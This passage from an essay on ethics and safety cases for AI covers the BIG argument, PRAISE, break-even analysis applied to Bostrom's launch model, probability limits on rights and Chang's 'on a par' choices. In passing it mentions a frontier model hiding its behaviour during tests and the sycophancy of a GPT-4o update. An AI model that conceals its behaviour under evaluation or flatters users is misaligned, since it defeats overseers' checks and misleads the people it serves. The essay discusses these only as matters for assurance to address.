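An ethics case can easily become a separate document that engineers never read. Habli and colleagues try to prevent this with the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Its top level is an ethics argument based on PRAISE. The next level is a safety argument for each complete system, such as a hospital's treatment service, and the level below that contains arguments about the AI models inside the system.

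A reviewer can then trace a concern from the top of the argument down to a decision about training. In the sepsis example, sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can injure patients. The original model recommended large jumps in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3 per cent. The developers changed the model's inputs and penalised large jumps during training, and the model's rate fell to 8 per cent.

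Dignity is harder to trace in this way, but Habli and colleagues describe a robot that helps people dress at home and can control the curtains. Its engineers might turn dignity into a rule that the robot closes the curtains before anyone undresses. If the user wants them open, that rule conflicts with her autonomy, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

Habli and colleagues use this layered structure to criticise safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that these cases concentrate on large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities and consider the model apart from any setting in which it is used. They call this work essential but incomplete. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone has the intention and resources to use the explanation, so an argument about the risk has to cover people and institutions as well as the model.

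Buhl and colleagues see less of a problem. They expect that the setting for a frontier safety case will often be open-ended use by many people, and they think a developer can write a case for that. The disagreement is partly about how much such a broad setting leaves out. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to rule these out with high confidence, then assess the risk as soon as somebody decides where to use the model.

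In the BIG argument, a general-purpose model gets its own module, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The developer also has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and could include manipulation or unfair treatment in the definition.

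Suppose Ufonia built a version of Dora on a general-purpose model. The model's developer could argue that the model does not hide its behaviour, Ufonia could argue that the calls are safe, and the hospital could argue that patients and clinicians share the benefits and risks fairly. If a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, there is no hospital to make the fairness argument. Habli and colleagues do not work through such a case. Their example of evidence for a general-purpose model is a government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tested the model's biological, cyber and software skills and its safeguards, but not its effect on autonomy or fairness.

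### Whether the argument settles a conflict

PRAISE settles some conflicts. For example, it doesn't allow an operator to offset the taxi drivers' loss with the passengers' gain if the drivers get nothing. For most others, it provides a place to record the disagreement and a procedure for discussing it.

Other rules from medical ethics can narrow the choice further. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) lists conditions that a trade-off should meet, including proportionality and the greatest possible benefit to the worst-off. Suppose a hospital's patients who use Dora currently wait three weeks for a follow-up, and those who need a human caller wait six. If the hospital moved staff to the human calls, everyone would wait four weeks. The rule about the worst-off favours moving the staff, because the longest wait falls from six weeks to four. But if the move also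 reduced clinicians' control over their working hours, someone would have to decide whether the clinicians or the patients are the worst-off, which the rule doesn't settle.

The discussion might also end without agreement. Porter and colleagues describe no vote or other fallback, so presumably the top claim would lack support and the system should not go ahead. That gives considerable power to anyone whose objection the others can't dismiss as unreasonable. It also favours leaving things as they are, which can also be unfair. A patient who would wait six weeks without Dora might reasonably reject a decision not to use it. An assurance case could address this by applying the same test to the alternatives, including doing nothing.

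### Who speaks for hundreds of millions of users

The robo-taxi operator could invite a few residents, drivers and disabled passengers to a meeting, but a chatbot with 500 million users affects people in nearly every situation, including many who never use it. Suppose one user in 10,000 depends on it for company every evening. That is 50,000 people, but a randomly chosen panel of 1,000 users would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them.

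A defender of PRAISE can reply that the test concerns reasons, so one person who explains the objection well can speak for all 50,000. That works if somebody has thought of the group. The organiser could also choose people deliberately, and Porter and colleagues ask for adequate representation of the most vulnerable. But whoever chooses the representatives strongly influences the result. If the developer chooses, it may prefer a patients' charity that already likes the product.

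Porter and colleagues allow trusted regulators to consent for people who cannot be asked, such as pedestrians. For a chatbot used in 100 countries, it is unclear which regulator that would be. Porter and colleagues also ask whether the list of affected people should include those who label training data, the miners who supply the raw materials, and future generations. They warn that keeping the list manageable can become "wilful myopia".

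### Whether a reviewer can reject the case

A reviewer can reject an ethics case for leaving out the taxi drivers or for citing evidence that doesn't exist, but she will find it harder to show that six months of retraining is too little. If the claim is that a model has less than a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe, she can at least compare the evidence with that figure. The standard "could not reasonably reject" has no figure, so the developer can always reply that her objection is unreasonable.

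Developers also have reasons to view their own cases favorably. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns of motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. A developer that wants to show its model is bad at hacking might, without meaning to deceive, choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the skill. In an ethics case, it might consult the clinicians who volunteered for the pilot and not those who refused.

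One remedy is to have someone else write the opposing case. Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers of frontier AI consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had already examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether an ethics case should have an opposing case. The city could pay the taxi drivers' union to write the case against the robo-taxis, so that the reviewer has reasons from an informed opponent as well as from the operator.

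A reviewer also needs the power to stop a system from being used. The critic Luke Munn calls AI ethics principles "toothless" because nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues answer that ethical frameworks increasingly inform regulation and approval. However, Dora already had regulatory clearance, and the workshops were voluntary. A participant who thought the calls were unfair to clinicians could say so, but the hospitals could keep using Dora.

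### Whether safety cases work at all

Critics point to the lack of firm evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The review highlighted how a safety case can become mere paperwork. If safety cases do not make nuclear plants or aircraft safer, there is less reason to expect ethics cases to make AI fairer.

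Defenders reply that such evidence is hard to produce, which Buhl and colleagues attribute to the nature of risk. Suppose, for example, that safety cases halve the rate of serious accidents, from one in every 1,000 plant-years to one in every 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 47,000 plant-years with safety cases and as many without. That is 470 plants in each group, running for a century. Industries have also tended to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they were changing other things as well.

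The reply explains why the evidence is limited, but it would apply equally to a method that had no effect. Defenders can add that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK. The practitioners who vouch for them see how a case changes a design and outsiders don't, but practitioners may also overrate a method they have spent years learning.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a different objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a safety case done properly is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection to cases that developers write at the end, but developers who gather evidence from the start may still look mainly for evidence that supports their case.

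For ethics cases, researchers could run a much smaller test, because they wouldn't have to wait for rare accidents. They could give the same hospital system to 20 teams and ask half to use PRAISE and half to use an ordinary checklist. Patients and clinicians who didn't know which method each team had used would then judge the problems each team found. The judges might disagree about how serious a problem was, but they could still say whether a team had missed something that mattered to them.

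## Letting a value count without giving it a number

The people who write an ethics case may agree that self-rule matters and still have no idea how much. An analyst can work out how large the value would have to be to change the decision, treat it as a limit that no option may cross, accept an incomplete ranking of the options, or record that the analysis leaves the value out. None of these techniques requires an exact number for self-rule, but each requires somebody to make a judgement.

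### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, an analyst works out how large an unmeasured value would have to be to reverse a decision. She then has to judge only whether the value is larger or smaller than that.

American regulators have used the technique for years. Since 1981, presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the method in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when benefits or costs they cannot quantify are likely to be important. OMB issued a new version in November 2023, but the Trump Administration ordered it to revoke that version and reinstate the old one in *Executive Order 14192* (2025). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February 2025.

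The best-known defence of the technique comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, discusses a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring $265 million to $396 million in benefits it could price. It went ahead because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. The department did no formal break-even analysis. With costs of $620 million and priced benefits of $396 million, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth at least $224 million for the rule to break even, or about 25 times the $9 million that agencies then used for one statistical life.

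Sunstein suggests three ways to make judgements about unquantified values less arbitrary. An agency can look for a lower or upper bound on the value. It can compare the value with something that already has a price, such as a statistical life. If neither is possible, it can state what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs.

He also answers the objection that dignity and money are incommensurable. He agrees that people value them in different ways, but argues that a government that protects dignity will still spend some particular amount on it. Working out that amount doesn't imply that dignity is the same kind of thing as money.

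### How bad extinction would have to be

The same technique works on the choice Bostrom models between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In his simplest model, a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, so people should accept any risk of extinction below 97 per cent. The calculation below extends that model and is not Bostrom's own.

Suppose extinction also costs each person something beyond their own lost years, such as the end of every human project and all later generations. Let *D* be the size of that loss, measured in years of the person's own life. Launching is then better if:

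(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × *D* > 40

*x* < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *D*)

When *D* is zero, the limit is 97 per cent, as before. The table shows how large *D* must be to lower the limit, without discounting and with the 3 per cent discount rate that Bostrom also considers.

| Highest acceptable risk | *D* without discounting | *D* with 3 per cent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1,320 years | None needed |
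| 20 per cent | 5,400 years | 39 years |
| 10 per cent | 12,200 years | 111 years |
| 1 per cent | 134,600 years | 1,405 years |

Someone who accepts the undiscounted model but would refuse a risk above 10 per cent must think that losing humanity's future is as bad for her as losing 12,200 years of her own life. Many people would find that figure absurdly high. At a 3 per cent discount rate the figure is 111 years, which a person who cares about later generations might well accept. Break-even analysis therefore still depends on the model's other assumptions, and shows only how large the missing value would have to be under them.

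*D* covers only what people would lose through extinction but not through ordinary deaths. A mother's concern for her daughter's survival, for example, does not belong in *D*. If she values her daughter's life as much as her own, she would count the years her daughter would have after a successful launch and the years she would have without one. Both sides of the comparison double, so the limit stays at 97 per cent.

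Sunstein's idea of a comparison case seems useful for judging whether *D* is plausible. Jones uses a value of $250,000 for a year of American life, and at that rate a $9 million statistical life is worth 36 years. If *D* could be no higher than 36, the highest acceptable risk would be 95 per cent without discounting and 21 per cent with it.

### Objections to break-even analysis

The legal scholar Daniel Farber distrusts comparisons of this kind. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), he points out that the $9 million figure comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a human one, but Farber replies that an otter's value depends on different things, such as tourism and its role in the ecosystem. Comparing the two, he writes, is like comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. Wheelchair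 access is also hard to compare with the $9 million, because its value may depend on what a whole population considers fair. An official who instead asked whether a country spends more on video games than on equality for disabled people might reach the opposite answer. The same objection applies to *D*, because wages for dangerous work reveal almost nothing about how much people want humanity to continue.

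Officials use break-even analysis when they know too little to give a single estimate, and Farber doubts that they will then be good at setting upper and lower bounds. Members of a group tend to reinforce one another's opinions, and people who have never seen a disaster tend to treat a small risk as no risk. He is particularly worried about cases where the value probably lies below the break-even point but might lie far above it.

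An analyst setting a limit on the acceptable risk of extinction should use the average value of *D*, which is harder to estimate than whether *D* is probably above 12,200. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *D* is 100 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 200,000. The average is 20,090, which lowers the limit to about 6 per cent. If she considered only that *D* is very likely to be below 12,200, she might wrongly accept a 10 per cent risk.

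Farber adds that break-even analysis encourages officials to treat a choice as yes or no. When the Department of Justice proposed national standards to prevent rape in prisons, the standards passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons that Farber finds dubious. Similarly, a developer that has shown a 20 per cent risk to be acceptable might stop trying to reduce it to 5 per cent.

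Someone must also decide whether the value passes the break-even point, and Farber sees no reason to trust an official's intuition over a bus driver's. He would rather survey the public. Sunstein doubts such surveys, because people often offer to pay about the same amount however large the environmental problem is. That would be a serious flaw in a survey about *D*, since people might give the same answer for the loss of one country as for the loss of everyone.

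An official can also abuse the technique by applying it to only one side of the comparison. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, criticizes him for showing only how it can increase the benefits of a rule. Sunstein says the same reasoning covers costs, such as the privacy travellers lose to airport scanners, but he concentrates on benefits because they are more often hard to quantify.

An October 2025 memo from OIRA on how agencies should repeal rules comes closer to abuse. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, describes it in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025). The memo lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". Private freedom is a real value and hard to price, but an agency that doesn't have to say how much freedom would justify the cost of a repeal can cite freedom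 to justify any repeal. Break-even analysis would require the agency to state that amount, which critics could then dispute.

### Rights as limits

People who see rights as limits on what may be done will object to every version of this sum. They want the analyst to discard any option that violates a right and then choose the best of what remains. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in 1974. The EU's AI Act sets limits of this kind by banning a few uses of AI, and Häggström would make the consent of most of humanity a condition for building superintelligence.

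Limits of this kind are easy to apply when everyone knows what each option will do. When nobody does, almost every option has some chance of violating a right. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three ways of handling its patients' records:

| Option | Extra patients saved each year | Chance of exposing records each year |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI system | 40 | 3 per cent |
| Restricted AI system | 30 | 0.8 per cent |
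| Paper records, as now | 0 | 0.1 per cent |

If the hospital may take no chance with confidentiality, it must reject all three options, including carrying on as it is. To avoid this, it can set a limit on the probability:

choose the option with the greatest benefit, provided that P(violation) ≤ ε

If ε is 1 per cent, the hospital chooses the restricted system. Farber mentions a rule of this type, the reliability constraint, which keeps the probability of a specified bad outcome below a set level. He cites work that applied it to climate change, where nobody knows how much warming would trigger an abrupt shift.

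Setting the limit involves some of the weighing that it was meant to replace. By keeping ε at 1 per cent, the hospital saves 10 fewer patients a year to avoid 2.2 percentage points of risk. A defender of rights can reply that the hospital never made such a trade, because some ways of saving patients are not permissible. That reply is convincing if the hospital would have to sell its records to pay for the system, but less so if the system brings a small chance of an accidental leak. The hospital already accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a leak in order to keep records at all.

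The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised another difficulty in 2006. Several actions can each stay within a probability limit but together exceed it. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide benefit claims as long as each decision has no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of denying someone a fair hearing. After 5,000 independent decisions at that limit, the chance that at least one person has been denied a fair hearing is over 99 per cent. If the city applied the same limit to all 5,000 decisions together, each one could carry a risk of only about 1 in 5 million.

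Someone therefore has to choose both the limit and what it applies to, and a developer that chooses them itself can do so in its own favour. It can apply the limit to single conversations, as in risk hacking, or measure a risk of 0.8 per cent and then announce a limit of 1 per cent. A reviewer could prevent the second by requiring the developer to publish the limit before it runs the tests.

A strict limit on risk can also lead to many deaths. In Bostrom's timing model, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people refused to launch until the risk was below 1 per cent, they would have to wait about 37 years, and about 60 per cent of those alive today would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Some people would find that acceptable for the sake of humanity's survival, but they couldn't tell from the limit alone how many deaths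 it would involve.

Limits work better on an organisation's actions than on their possible results. Anyone can check before a launch whether a vote on it took place. A developer can also promise never to train a model to claim that it is human, and an auditor could look for breaches in the training records. The developer doesn't have to choose an ε for such a promise, but the promise doesn't address harm that the developer causes by accident.

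### Neither better, worse nor equal

Sometimes people compare two options carefully and still can't rank them. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the small-improvement argument to make the case that such options are often not equally good.

Suppose a town can use an AI system to decide benefit claims in a day, or officials who take three weeks but explain their decisions in person. A councillor thinks neither option is better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to the AI system, even making it an hour faster, would make it the better choice. But saving an hour probably wouldn't settle the matter for her, so the two options were not equal.

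Other philosophers accept this step but explain it differently. One option may be better without the councillor knowing which, "better" may be too vague to give an answer, or the two options may be impossible to compare. Chang rejects this last explanation by imagining a benefits office so bad that the AI system is clearly better, then improving the office in tiny steps until it is as good as the real one. She argues that no tiny step could make two comparable options impossible to compare. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

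Chang concludes that the options are comparable and "on a par". Neither is better, nor are they equal, and the choice may still matter a great deal. If the councillor merely lacks information, she should look for more, but if the options are on a par, more information may not help, and the council has to decide what kind of town it wants to run.

### Rejecting only what always loses

An analyst can use an incomplete ranking to narrow a choice. She scores each option on each value, allows a range of weights, and rejects an option only if another one beats it under every weight in the range. Suppose she scores three options from 0 to 10 on welfare and on self-rule, and *w* is the weight on welfare:

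total = *w* × welfare + (1 − *w*) × self-rule

If people's views about *w* range from 0.3 to 0.7, the totals are:

| Option | Welfare | Self-rule | Total at *w* = 0.3 | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

B beats C by one point under every weight, so the analyst can reject C without knowing how much self-rule matters. The choice between A and B depends on the weight. They tie at a weight of about 0.56, where 2 + 8*w* = 7 − *w*, and people with weights on opposite sides of that point will prefer different options.

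The small-improvement pattern also appears here. If A's welfare score rises from 10 to 10.5, the tie moves to about 0.53, still within the range, so the improvement doesn't settle the choice. Disagreement or ignorance about a single correct weight would produce the same table, so this pattern doesn't prove Chang right.

The rule avoids a fixed exchange rate between welfare and self-rule, but someone still has to give self-rule a score of 7 in one option and 2 in another. An analyst who can only rank the options on each value can still reject C, which is worse than B on both, but she can't calculate where A and B tie.

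The exact wording of her rule also matters. A compromise that scores 8 for welfare and 4 for self-rule would beat A when *w* is 0.3 and beat B when *w* is 0.7, so neither option beats it under every weight. But it doesn't come first under any weight, so a stricter rule that keeps only possible winners would reject it, even though people who disagree about *w* might well settle on it.

Whoever sets the range can control the result. A developer that prefers A could claim that every reasonable person puts *w* between 0.6 and 0.7, and B would drop out. The rule can also lead to a worse option over a series of choices. Under the original range, it permits a move from B to A, since both are allowed. If B is then no longer available, it also permits a move from A to C, because C beats A at weights below 0.44. The council could end up with C, which is worse than B on both values. A record of earlier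 options would help, because a reviewer could see that the council had once turned down something better than C.

### Hard choices in building AI

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's idea to the development of AI systems. They use her account to identify where a technical decision is also a choice between values, without trying to prove the account correct.

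Their main case is a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The ACLU reported that 40 per cent of the false matches were of people of colour, and concluded that the police should not use the system. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

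A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that Amazon and the ACLU also disagreed about what "safe" means, so changing the threshold would not fully settle the dispute. Amazon judged the system by whether it worked as the company had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by whether it protected people who had made no such agreement. People disagree in a similar way about whether engineers should improve the tool until cities can trust it, or cities should first reform the institutions that would use it.

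Dobbe and colleagues conclude that purely quantitative thresholds cannot settle hard choices. They want developers to give affected people ways to object during design, training and deployment, and to revise the system's limits in response. This would probably reveal disagreements sooner. How it would resolve them is less clear, because a police force, a civil liberties group and a company could all object to each other's proposals indefinitely.

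A developer can also use the idea of parity as an excuse. In Chang's account, someone whose options are on a par can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. That is reasonable when a person chooses her own career. But a company that declares privacy and profit to be on a par, and then commits itself to profit, is choosing for people who might have committed to privacy.

### Ordering values by wisdom

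Another way to rank values without scoring them is to ask people which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed a method for this at the Meaning Alignment Institute and describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to give language models a better guide to behaviour than a short list of vague principles.

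A chatbot first interviews each participant about how a model should respond to a difficult request, such as a young Christian woman's question about whether to have an abortion. It turns the answers into a "values card", which describes what the person thinks is important in that situation. One participant wanted the model to encourage the woman to make her own choice without imposing any agenda. Another wanted it to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Two people on opposite sides of a political argument can see the sense in both of these values, which are more specific than "freedom" or "tradition".

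Participants then see pairs of cards and say which is wiser for that situation, without having to say by how much. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to another, and together the arrows form a "moral graph". Some pairs of cards may have no arrow between them, so the ranking can be incomplete.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled those people experts.

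These results are encouraging for such a divisive subject. They show that people accepted the procedure, but they don't show that it finds the wisest values. The language model that conducts the interviews and writes the cards could also influence what people say they value. Somebody still has to choose the participants, the situations and the number of votes an arrow needs, and a developer could choose only situations in which its model already behaves well.

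The method works better for giving advice than for settling conflicts over who gains and who loses. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the best approach to situations that are fundamentally about power. The taxi drivers who would lose their work to a robo-taxi service might agree with its passengers about which values are wise and still want two years' pay in compensation.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers left training a model on the graph to future work. In 2025, a larger group that included all three extended the idea as "full-stack alignment", in which institutions as well as AI systems would work from detailed descriptions of people's values. No published forecast or safety case appears to have used a moral graph. A developer could use one as evidence for a claim such as "the model's advice respects people's autonomy", by showing that the model's answers follow the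 values that participants judged wiser. The graph would be less useful to a forecaster, because an ordering of values doesn't indicate how likely anything is.

### Recording an omission

The least demanding technique is to state that the analysis leaves a value out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for this in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. Organisations that follow it should identify the risks of their AI systems, measure the most significant ones first, and document any they will not or cannot measure. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make the risk either high or low, so organisations shouldn't treat an unmeasured risk as zero.

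NIST's provision covers both risks that an organisation could measure but has decided not to and risks that nobody can measure. A useful record would separate the two, because a lack of time calls for a different response than the lack of any method. It would also include the name of the person who accepted the omission.

Someone must still decide what the omission means for the decision, and a note such as "This analysis does not cover loss of self-rule" is little help because it could appear in any safety case. The analyst can make the note more useful by adding a break-even figure. In the version of Bostrom's model where people live for another 60 years after a launch and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, she could write that the decision reverses if losing self-rule makes life more than 17 per cent worse. A board might then at least discuss whether so large a loss is likely.

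Even a well-known concern can have no effect if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but launched the model without testing for it. A reviewer could require an explicit decision on each recorded omission before a release, so that someone at least has to read the list.

An organisation can also use an honest statement of uncertainty to stop counting a value. In a rule on gas turbine emissions published on 15 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods. It said the old figures had implied more certainty than the evidence justified. The agency would still estimate the reduction in emissions. In a headline quoted in Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the New York Times said the agency had valued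 human life at "Zero Dollars".

Mondaq calls that criticism exaggerated, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. But if the published comparison gives costs in dollars and health benefits only in words, officials and the public may still give health too little weight, as the experiments on job candidates and charities suggest. An agency that distrusts its own price for health could publish a break-even figure instead. For example, a rule that cost $100 million and prevented 20 deaths a year would be worthwhile if preventing each death was worth more than $5 million.
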